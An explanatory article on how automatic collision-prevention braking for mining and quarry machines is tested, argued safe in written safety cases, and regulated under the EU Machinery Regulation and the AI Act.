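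The scheme therefore includes tests of the complete system on a real machine in conditions closer to those of a mine. Satellite signals don't reach underground, so the Pretoria group built a measuring system from lidar, cameras and radar to test products there.

By 2019 the group had carried out 27 tests on systems from 12 suppliers, according to a conference talk by Herman Hamersma, one of the researchers (International Mining, 2019). Suppliers often did not know how their own system was expected to perform. This is a serious problem because testers cannot judge whether a system brakes too early or too late without knowing where it should start braking. Suppliers said they had underestimated how complex their systems were, and their products improved.

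### The passes of 2026

In 2026 several companies announced that they had passed the university's tests at technology readiness level 4, or TRL4. NASA developed this scale, which runs from 1 to 9. At level 4 a technology works under controlled conditions, at level 7 a prototype works in its real setting, and at level 9 the finished product has worked successfully in use. The scale is separate from the EMESRT levels, so an EMESRT level 9 braking system can be at TRL4.

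| Company | Announced | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | March 2026 | Its latest Vehicle Intervention System for open pits |
| Mine Safe Global | July 2026 | A detection system and the interface that commands the machine |
| Torsa | July 2026 | A collision management system for surface mines |
| Komatsu South Africa | 2026 | Collision prevention built into its own machines |

Each company claims a "first" or a "second", but in different categories. Komatsu, for example, was the first manufacturer of surface mining machines to pass. Its tests went from the laboratory to light vehicles at the Gerotek proving ground, then to a cordoned-off area at a customer's mine, according to Mining Focus Africa's *Komatsu South Africa Achieves TRL4 Certification For Surface Mining Collision Prevention*. Cordoning off the area excludes the traffic, people and routine close approaches that cause many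 false interventions.

All these tests come before independent testing in live operation. Hexagon's mining president called the pass verification "in a controlled environment before moving to integrated site testing", according to Global Mining Review's *Hexagon Vehicle Intervention System first and only open-pit Level 9 solution*. Torsa still has to take the TRL7 and TRL9 tests in working mines.

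Suppliers have brought systems to market without waiting for the later stages. *Torsa passes world’s most stringent safety certification for anti-collision systems*, from Torsa's distributor Aptella, describes the system as already working in live mines. *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that Hexagon launched its new system worldwide in September. The law had already required automatic braking on diesel machines for more than three years before the first open-pit level 9 product passed at TRL4.

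### What a system has to do to pass

The specification covers compatibility with the message standard, record keeping, self-diagnosis, detection and tracking, warnings, and interventions. Torsa says the testers separately assessed six parts of the system: the interface, log, self-diagnostics, detection, alert and controller.

Assessing each component separately makes faults easier to locate, but it can't replace a test of the whole chain. If detection, the controller and the interface each fail in 1% of emergencies, the brake could fail in up to 3%, since a failure in any one of them is enough to prevent braking. Electra Mining's *Mine Safe Global Achieves World-First Dual MOSH TRL4 Verification for Collision Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about the link between detecting a hazard and commanding the machine, though it is promoting a product that passed assessments of both.

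The tests include checks for false alarms. In one of Torsa's scenarios, the operator parks with up to six vehicles around the machine, and the system must not distract them with false alerts. In others, vehicles pass each other on straight and curved roads. But none of the companies' announcements gives the number of runs, the score or a numerical limit on false interventions. A buyer who reads that a system passed therefore can't tell whether it avoided false interventions in five parking manoeuvres or in 500.

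Bickson and colleagues listed the lack of test methods for false positives among the gaps in their field. They found one numerical limit, in SAE J1741, a 1999 standard for reversing alarms that respond to objects. Testers place a dummy outside the detection zone, move a sheet of plywood across at a distance of twice the zone's length, and lay out five cinder blocks to imitate kerbs and stones. The alarm passes if it reacts in fewer than 10% of the tests. That limit may be tolerable for an alarm, but it would be far too lenient for automatic braking. At a false-positive rate of 9%, which would pass, a loader that approaches trucks 200 times a shift would make 18 needless stops.

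The Australian project offers a better basis for a specification. It uses four versions of each encounter, in which two vehicles are on course to clearly collide, barely collide, barely miss or clearly miss. The near misses matter most when testing for false interventions, because almost any system can avoid intervening when a truck passes with plenty of room. A specification could require, for example, that there be no more than one false intervention in 300 near misses and that the speeds and gaps be published.

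ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, part 3 of the same series, covers slowing, stopping and preventing motion but not steering away from an object, so a supplier whose product steers would need different tests. A TRL4 pass is not the third-party conformity assessment that some laws require.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the machine does its normal work and the operator has full control. The new system receives the sensor data it would get in use and records when it would have braked. This gives a realistic count of false interventions, including those from dust, dirty cameras and close approaches to trucks. A mine with 50 trucks would collect 3,000 hours of this data in about four days.

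Shadow mode doesn't record the times when the system should have intervened but didn't. To find these, engineers need a separate source, such as radio tags on workers, a second camera or a sample of video that someone watches in full. Engineers also can't learn from shadow mode how an operator would react to a sudden stop.

Shadow mode also poses an ethical problem, because if the system correctly commands a stop and the operator doesn't brake, the machine may hit somebody whom automatic braking might have saved. A mine can reduce this danger by keeping its existing protection switched on, or by letting the new system warn the operator without applying the brake. Warnings make the results harder to interpret, since a warned operator will often brake earlier.

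### Judging what would have happened

Suppose a loader brakes automatically 3 metres from a truck, and the operator insists that they were about to brake. The intervention was false if the operator is right, but it prevented a collision if they had forgotten the truck. The recording looks the same in both cases because the system braked before the operator could. In shadow mode the system would not have braked, so the record would show whether the operator did.

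Shadow mode still leaves some cases to the reviewer's judgment. If the operator brakes hard half a second after the system would have, the reviewer has to decide whether the operator was skilled or lucky. Betschinske and Peters distinguish three criteria for whether braking was necessary: whether the driver would have wanted it, whether the situation was dangerous, and whether there would otherwise have been a collision. These criteria lead to different conclusions when a car passes very close to a cyclist without touching them.

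Their method uses the third test and calculates the collision that the driver's reaction may have prevented:

1. It starts from the moment when the system would have braked.
2. It keeps the recorded movement of the other vehicle or person.
3. It keeps the car's recorded path but replaces its speed, as if the driver had continued with the same acceleration and never reacted.
4. If the two would have collided within the prediction period, the braking counts as correct. Otherwise it counts as false.

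The method also counts a braking event as false if the recorded vehicles overlap, since an overlap usually means the position data are wrong. The researchers wanted any errors to make the system look worse, so that a dangerous false braking would not be counted as correct.

Three reviewers with a background in automotive engineering then watched replays of the activations. The researchers removed doubtful recordings, which left 204 activations to compare. The table shows how often the reviewers agreed with the method after seeing its answer.

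| The method's answer | Activations | Median reviewer agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct braking | 36 | 94.5% | 42% |
| False braking | 168 | 97.6% | about 92% |

These rates measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows what would have happened. Seeing the method's answers first may also have swayed the reviewers, but the ratings they gave before seeing them were, on average, closer to the method's answers than to each other's. All three reviewers gave the same rating on the overall question for only 73% of activations. They could see only a view from above, and might have agreed more often if they had seen video from the driver's seat.

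Most disagreements about correct brakings involved cars that would have avoided the collision by braking very slightly harder or accelerating slightly less. All the disagreements about false brakings involved close passes. Betschinske and Peters advise against replacing human reviewers with the method for now, but suggest using it for a first sort or to check consistency.

The method would need a substantial change before it could score automatic braking on a loader. A loader approaching a truck to fill it would nearly always hit the truck if the operator never braked, so the method would count almost every automatic braking there as correct, even when it interrupted a good approach. It might be better to compare automatic braking with where the same operator usually starts to brake, which the mine could measure in shadow mode. Automatic braking that starts before that point would then count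 as false unless something else, such as a person beside the truck, made it necessary.

### Limited release

Only a live trial can show how corrections affect people and production. At the platinum mine described above, production fell by 13.28% after the loaders got the system. Hamersma reported initial falls of up to 30% in some cases, and safety sometimes became worse during installation. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes at the mine, but losses this large would be hard to ignore.

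Lourens recommends starting with one section or shaft, and using warnings before automatic braking. Lourens's presentation draws on Two Rivers, a South African platinum mine where the supplier installed its systems over several years. It also calls for cold commissioning, which generally means setting up and checking equipment before it goes into production. At one of the mine's shafts, extensive changes to the plan raised the project's cost and moved its finish date. Machines were often unavailable when the installers needed them, which led to long overtime and fatigue. The schedule can therefore affect safety, because a tired technician can easily mount a sensor at the wrong angle.

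The mine should decide before the trial what will end it. A team that has spent a year on a project can always find a reason why the latest problem doesn't count. Reasonable stop criteria for a trial on six trucks might be:

- one missed intervention that endangers a person;
- 13 or more false interventions in a week;
- an operator covering a sensor or bypassing the brake;
- a fall in production of more than 5% that lasts a month.

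The limit of 13 false interventions a week is calculated for the mine used in earlier examples, where six trucks work about 700 hours a week. If the mine accepts one false intervention per 100 hours, a system with exactly that rate will average seven a week, but chance alone will produce 13 or more in about one week in 37. If the true rate is twice the acceptable one, the trial will reach the limit in about 64% of weeks. A lower limit would catch a bad system sooner but would also halt a good one more often.

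That kind of calculation doesn't work for missed interventions, because the trial could finish without a real test of the brake's main purpose. The six trucks would run for 9,000 hours in three months. If the operators make one dangerous error every 10,000 hours on average, there is a 41% chance that they make none during the trial.

Ending a trial can also create a legal problem. A South African mine that switches off automatic braking because it works badly may no longer comply with the regulations. It would then have to find another way to comply or take the machines out of service, so it has a strong incentive to leave a bad system on. The mine should agree on a fallback with the regulator before the trial starts.

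### How many hours are enough

Suppose a system works for n hours without a failure. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs to test it for 3 million hours without a failure.

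| Rate to rule out | Hours needed | 6 trucks | 50 trucks | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1 month | 4 days | Half a day |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 8 years | 1 year | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 83 years | 10 years | 18 months |

Each truck in the table works 6,000 hours a year, and each of the 1,000 machines works 2,000. One failure during testing raises the requirement in the last row from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million, which would take the 1,000 machines 28 months.

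A good system can easily miss the target of 3 million test hours without a failure. A system that fails on average once in 3 million hours is three times better than required, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test. Even a system ten times better than required has a 26% chance.

Hexagon's published experience shows how far ordinary trials are from demonstrating such figures. Judd writes in *VIS sets new standard for open-pit collision prevention*, on the company's blog, that the system was tested for more than 10,000 hours in a working mine before its launch in 2017. Even if there had been no failures, which Judd doesn't claim, this would only rule out a failure rate above about one in 3,300 hours. These tests also covered the earlier generation, not the one that passed in 2026.

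A manufacturer can test for missed interventions much faster by counting emergencies instead of hours. If operators make one dangerous error every 10,000 hours, 3 million hours contain about 300 errors. If the system stops the machine in time in all 300 cases, its chance of missing any given error is below about 1%, so dangerous misses happen less than once in a million hours. The manufacturer could stage 300 emergencies on a proving ground in a few weeks.

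This works only if the staged emergencies resemble real ones. Three hundred runs at the same dummy on the same dry pad provide little more evidence than one run. The runs need to vary in light, dust, slope, load and posture, roughly in proportion to how often those conditions occur on site. The calculation also depends on the operators' error rate, which may rise if they come to trust the brake.

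### Counting earlier evidence

Manufacturers rarely start from nothing, since an earlier version may have run for years. One way to use that record is to add part of it to the new hours. If the old version ran for n₀ hours without a failure, and w is the share of those hours that engineers consider relevant, the limit becomes

3 / (n + w n₀)

This follows from Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier evidence with new data, assuming that every failure rate is equally plausible at the start. With 2 million failure-free hours on the old version, full credit (w = 1) leaves 1 million hours to test, while half credit (w = 0.5) leaves 2 million. The data don't determine w. A manufacturer that wants to release next month has a reason to choose a high value, so it should explain its choice and show the results at lower values.

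Simulated hours should count for very little in this formula unless someone has compared the simulator closely with the real machine. They are more useful for finding failures. If a million simulated approaches produce 40 failures, and 35 of them involve a crouching person near a wall, the engineers know what to fix and which situation to recreate on the proving ground.

### When an update resets the count

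What an update changes determines how much of the old record still applies. A new log format doesn't change braking decisions, so the earlier hours still count. If engineers change a fixed rule, such as the waiting time before the brake releases, they can work out which situations it affects and retest those. Retraining a learned detector, however, can change its response to any image. The new version may detect more crouching people but fewer people in orange rain jackets, and nobody can tell this by inspecting the network.

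The safest assumption after retraining is that w is close to zero. Frequent updates then limit how low a failure rate a manufacturer can demonstrate. A fleet of 1,000 machines collects 500,000 hours in three months. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every quarter, it cannot demonstrate a failure rate below about one per 167,000 hours for any version, however many years the fleet has been running.

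Manufacturers can recover some of the lost evidence if they keep the raw sensor data. They can replay old recordings through the new detector and examine every moment where its output differs from the old version's, which may be a few hundred scenes out of millions. Storing only the seconds around each braking isn't enough, because the new version may fail in places where the old one worked. The new version can also run in shadow mode on the whole fleet, accumulating operating hours while the old one still controls the brakes and protects people on the site.

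## The written safety case and its approval

A safety case is a written explanation of why a machine's tests resemble the real work and why its remaining failures are tolerable. Someone has to give this explanation because test results alone don't show that the machine is safe enough to sell. Putting it in writing lets a reviewer dispute a particular step.

### A safety case for a loader that brakes for people

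Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a wheel loader that brakes automatically when it is about to reverse into someone. The main claim has to be narrow enough to check, so it includes the conditions of use. Five smaller claims support it:

- With automatic braking, the loader is acceptably safe for people on foot behind it, in daylight, at up to 10 km/h and on slopes of up to 10%.
  - The system detects dangerous operator errors in time.
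  - The correction brings the loader to a safe state.
  - False interventions add less risk than the brake removes.
  - The loader handles failures and lost links safely.
  - Updates keep the other claims true.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staged emergencies with dummies in varied postures, clothing and light | Real errors may happen in scenes that nobody staged |
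| Safe state | Stopping distances at full load on the steepest permitted slope, wet and dry | Standing still is dangerous if rocks are falling or a truck is coming |
| False interventions | False stops counted in shadow mode, injuries and near misses in limited release | Injuries from false stops are too rare to measure before release |
| Failures and lost links | Tests with cut cables, frozen images and a dead radio | Testers try only the faults they have thought of |
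| Updates | Replayed recordings, new staged tests and a record of every version | Retraining can change the detector's response to any image |

The conditions in the main claim affect how much the evidence must cover. With a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the loader stops from 10 km/h in about 3.3 metres on level ground, but needs 5.2 metres when reversing down a 10% slope. If braking starts 4 metres from a person, the loader would pass every test in a level yard but hit someone on the ramp.

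The claim about false interventions is probably the hardest to prove. Suppose operators make one dangerous error every 10,000 hours, the brake catches 90% of them, and one uncaught error in 100 injures someone. The brake then prevents one injury every 1.1 million hours. At one false intervention per 100 hours, it also makes about 11,000 needless stops in that time, so it causes more injuries than it prevents if more than one needless stop in 11,000 injures someone. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 33,000 needless stops without an injury, or 3.3 million hours of work. A thousand loaders would take 20 months to work that many hours. Before release, the manufacturer can only argue that a stop from 10 km/h is too gentle to hurt a belted operator and that the site keeps other vehicles at a distance. That may be a good argument, but the safety case should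 label it as a judgement.

The automatic brake works without the remote link, so a lost link is easier to handle. But if an engineer can change the braking threshold remotely, the connection may drop during the change. The loader should keep its old settings until it has received and checked the complete new set.

A reviewer should also ask whether the five claims are enough. Managers who trust the brake might remove the fence that kept people out of the quarry yard, which would expose more people without making any of the claims false. Also, even if each claim has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%, assuming they are independent.

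### Finding the dangers in shared control

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that can break. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that these methods work well when failures come from broken components and the system's behaviour is mostly predictable. But an AI system can contribute to an accident while working as its developers trained it to.

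System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a loss of control. It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses to prevent, such as a worker's death, and the hazardous states that can lead to them, such as a loader moving towards someone who is within its stopping distance.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For the loader, this includes the operator, the automatic brake, the remote engineer and the quarry manager.
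3. They ask when each command would be dangerous.
4. They work out what could cause each dangerous command and write requirements to prevent it.

A command can be dangerous because it is missing, unneeded, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long. When the system and the operator share control of a machine, the analysts have to consider these possibilities for both.

| Problem | Automatic brake | Operator |
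|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not brake for a worker behind the loader | Does not brake for a worker the camera can't see |
| Unneeded | Stops the loader in the path of a truck | Overrides a correct stop |
| Mistimed | Starts braking 2 metres from the worker | Brakes only after the alarm |
| Stopped too soon | Releases when the worker crouches | Eases off the pedal on feeling the system brake |

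The last row shows why analysing each controller separately is not enough. It is reasonable for an operator to ease off because the system is braking, and for the system to brake lightly because the operator is already braking hard. If both happen within the same half-second, the loader may brake less than intended. The analysts could require the system to keep braking at full force until the loader has stopped, whatever the operator does with the brake pedal.

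Barrett and colleagues developed prompts for finding such causes in AI systems, but they list hybrid human and AI controllers among the cases they have not fully addressed. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are, so it helps to decide what the safety case must cover but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Arguing for a learned detector

STPA can produce a requirement such as "detect crouching people", but the manufacturer still has to show that a trained network meets it. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, explains in *Safe machines* (2021) that the training data cover only some of the possible inputs, so nobody can reliably rule out a wrong decision on the others.

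Researchers at the University of York published a method for this in 2021 called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. For the loader, the stages might look like this:

1. Scope: the detector has to find people behind the loader, and other software decides when to brake.
2. Requirements: the engineers turn the safety need into a measurable target. If the detector takes ten images a second and the brake waits for five of them, the loader travels another 1.4 metres at 10 km/h. Added to the 5.2 metres for stopping on the slope, this makes 6.6 metres, so the detector might have to find anyone within 7 metres.
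3. Data: they collect images of people standing, crouching and lying down, in the clothing, dust and light found at quarries.
4. Training: they train the network and record why they chose its design.
5. Verification: people outside the development team test the network on images that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: the engineers install it on the loader and repeat the tests with the real camera, computer and brakes.

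The most complete public example is from road vehicles. In 2022 a Swedish team led by Markus Borg published a full AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, together with the software. A radar first detects an object that the car is about to hit, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The requirements allowed the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to make false detections in at most 0.1% of images.

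SMIRK has a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for things the detector wasn't trained on. This reduces false interventions, but the network could also reject an image of a pedestrian in an unusual costume, and the car would then not brake. A needless stop does little harm when a loader is moving at walking pace, so it might be better for the loader to brake when the image is unfamiliar.

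The SMIRK team trained and tested the system in a simulator, with one pedestrian at a time on a simple rural road in good daylight. Their safety case therefore shows how to build the argument, but not that a real car with SMIRK would be safe. In a 2023 safety case, York researchers and a space company applied AMLAS to a satellite system for detecting wildfires.

Companies that put vehicles on the road publish less. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, announced in 2025 that it had completed its safety case for a route between Dallas and Houston. Its public framework has five main claims: that the truck drives proficiently, fails safely, improves continuously, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. Outsiders can examine the framework but can't check most of the evidence for its claims.

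### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Leveson is also a prominent critic of safety cases. In 2011 she argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case was about a year old and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They had also left many of the identified hazards unresolved. A quarry loader's manufacturer could make the same mistake of assuming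 the machine is safe because it has a long clean record.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was badly done and that the remedy is to write better ones. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and suggested the name "risk case" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that engineers search for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. Defenders also say that a checklist doesn't remove bias either, since an engineer can tick a box as wishfully as write an argument, and that it may have no box for a new danger.

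These replies are reasonable, but neither side has much experimental evidence. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by paying a separate team for every serious flaw it finds in the loader's safety case. The team could try to get the loader to hit a dummy without breaking any of the stated conditions. If the team managed this in the first week, the manufacturer would learn more than it would from another hundred successful runs.

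### Why reliability targets fit learned detectors badly

Manufacturers normally show that a safety function is dependable by meeting a numerical target for its failures. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, has five performance levels. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows roughly how the two sets of levels correspond for functions that machines use often or continuously.

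| ISO 13849 level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | IEC 61508 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000–100,000 hours | None |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000–330,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 330,000–1 million hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1–10 million hours | SIL 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10–100 million hours | SIL 3 |

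ISO 13849 includes a chart for choosing the level. The designer judges how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the danger. A reversing loader can kill, and people are often nearby. The chart therefore gives level d if a worker can usually step aside, and otherwise level e, which is ten times stricter.

These failure rates mainly cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but a learned detector can miss a person even when all the hardware works. Suppose the brake's hardware fails once in a million hours and a check every ten working hours finds any fault. The chance that the brake is out of order at a given moment is then about 0.0005%. If the detector misses 1% of people, a miss is about 2,000 times as likely as a hardware fault to leave the worker unprotected. A supplier could truthfully advertise hardware at the edge of level d, and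 the buyer would still know almost nothing about how often the detector misses people, which is the main danger.

The standards deal with software mistakes through the development process. For ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and test every branch. A neural network may contain millions of numbers, and engineers can't trace a requirement such as detecting a crouching person to any one of them. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

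One solution is to leave the learned detector outside the certified safety function and add a simpler sensor or runtime monitor that engineers can assess in the usual way. A laser scanner can reliably stop a loader before it touches anything, but it can't distinguish a worker from a gravel pile, which is why the manufacturer chose a learned detector. The loader would stop constantly while filling its bucket.

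Learned systems that control the machine directly, instead of just detecting people, are even harder to approve. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models for robot arms against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

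Standards bodies are trying to fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risks and methods for three cases: AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It is a technical report (TR), which informs engineers but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it the way it can with ISO 13849.

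Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, part 1 covers terminology, processes, techniques and system designs for the same three uses. Engineers are to use it with existing functional-safety standards, so it will not replace the failure-rate targets in those standards. Comments on the committee draft of part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

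*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO's document for carmakers, covers the whole life of an AI system, including its data, its testing and the evidence that a safety argument needs. A loader manufacturer could use much of it, but would have to justify each step for a machine that works among people on foot and has no lanes to follow.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers loaders, cranes and presses, but largely leaves trains, aircraft, road vehicles and farm tractors to other laws.

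The regulation doesn't demand a safety case by that name. Manufacturers have to carry out a risk assessment and keep technical documentation, and several of the requirements resemble the claims in the loader's case:

- foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations;
- a lost network connection must not do so either;
- protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command;
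- the machine must always be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely.

The regulation gives no failure rate for any of these, so the manufacturer still depends on standards such as ISO 13849 to decide how much reliability is enough.

For most machines, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. For a short list of riskier products, it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check an individual machine. It charges a fee, but it may not design, sell or advise on the products it assesses.

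The list includes safety components and built-in systems that rely on machine learning for a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The European Union's stated reason is that these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data can make harm more likely and more severe.

### What counts as self-evolving

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning at the quarry clearly qualifies, but nearly all detectors on sale stop learning before they leave the factory. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that even these count, because their behaviour is learned and harder to predict than ordinary software's. Intertek sells such assessments and would gain from a broad reading.

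Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. This reading fits the wording better, since "self-evolving" would add nothing if every learned system qualified. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also exempt "software incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions. This passage doesn't settle the matter, because a finished detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its decisions. The reasons given for independent assessment favour the broad reading, in which every learned system qualifies, because a finished detector is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that is still learning.

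The practical effect depends on how the manufacturer sells the detector. The table gives the likely result for a detector that has stopped learning.

| How it reaches the customer | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate safety component | Notified body | Manufacturer alone, but only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements |
| Built into the loader | Notified body, for that system only | Manufacturer alone |

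The law presumes that anyone who follows a harmonised European standard complies with it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standard under the Regulation covers AI yet. Someone who separately sells a person detector based on machine learning may therefore need a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters most for built-in systems, such as the example loader's.

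Manufacturers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and lifting equipment asked the European Commission to postpone the AI provisions by at least 24 months, partly because the term was unclear. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that European trade unions objected in November 2025, arguing that independent assessment is crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI and that a delay would create more uncertainty. In early 2026 the manufacturers dropped the request without giving a reason, but still asked for more time on cybersecurity.

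The Commission is preparing a guide that may clarify the term. On 5 November 2026 its machinery expert group endorsed the first four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November that the editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding, so a court could disagree with it.

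### Records and later changes

The regulation requires a machine to log the versions of safety software uploaded after its sale, along with data about each "intervention", for five years after the upload. "Intervention" here most likely means someone changing or tampering with the machine's software or hardware, not the machine correcting its operator. Self-evolving systems with some autonomy must also record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

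If the narrow reading is right, the loader's finished detector would probably fall outside the one-year duty. The five-year log would then record which software was running when the loader hit someone, but not what the detector had found. Both records also exist only to prove compliance to the authorities, so manufacturers still need to design an event record for accident investigators.

Someone who changes a machine after its sale can become legally responsible for its compliance. The European Union counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

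1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It requires a new guard or protective device that involves changing the existing safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength.

For example, a quarry might connect another company's automatic brake to its old loaders. If this creates a danger of sudden stops on the ramp, and fixing it involves changing the loader's safety controls, the company that makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duty to assess the loader.

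A manufacturer's planned update doesn't meet the first condition, even if it makes detection worse. The manufacturer is supposed to cover planned updates in its original risk assessment. If a notified body approved the design, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that may affect compliance. This works badly for planned retraining, because the manufacturer can't assess in advance what the network will learn. A notified body could ask the manufacturer to agree on a fixed set of tests for every retrained version, and to withhold any version that fails one.

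### The AI omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in some products. A loader with a learned detector could therefore have come under two sets of rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus and published on 24 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, so the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery.

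The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules adopted under powers from Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation will first apply for about 18 months without them. The move itself adds no delay, because the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, to the same date.

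The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most quality corrections will therefore stay outside the high-risk rules. Tip-off assist would normally be one of them, but it might count as a safety component if a fault could overload trucks so badly that they took much longer to stop.

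Supporters of the move want to avoid double regulation. In PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machine builders' association VDMA argues that the law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI. The European Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine.

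The saving may be smaller than this suggests. The AI Act already let manufacturers of Section A products check its requirements as part of their ordinary product assessment, so many would not have needed a second one. If the delegated acts copy the AI Act closely, manufacturers will do much the same work under a different law. VDMA itself warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution could create even more confusion, and recommended keeping the original provisions if lawmakers could not agree on a real simplification.

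Opponents can point out that lawmakers approved the move before anyone knew what the replacement rules would be. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either asks for more time, but they can't rewrite it. The list of rules that the Commission must carry over also leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including employers' duty to tell workers before introducing such a system. National employment law may require this anyway, but the protection will no longer be the same across the EU.

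The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects the omnibus, because AI in a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product needs an independent assessment. If the narrow reading prevails, finished detectors, the most common type, would need no notified body when built into a loader, and the new AI requirements of 2028 would not cover them either. A quarry that doesn't want to depend on the outcome can ask the manufacturer for an independent review of the safety case before it buys the loader.
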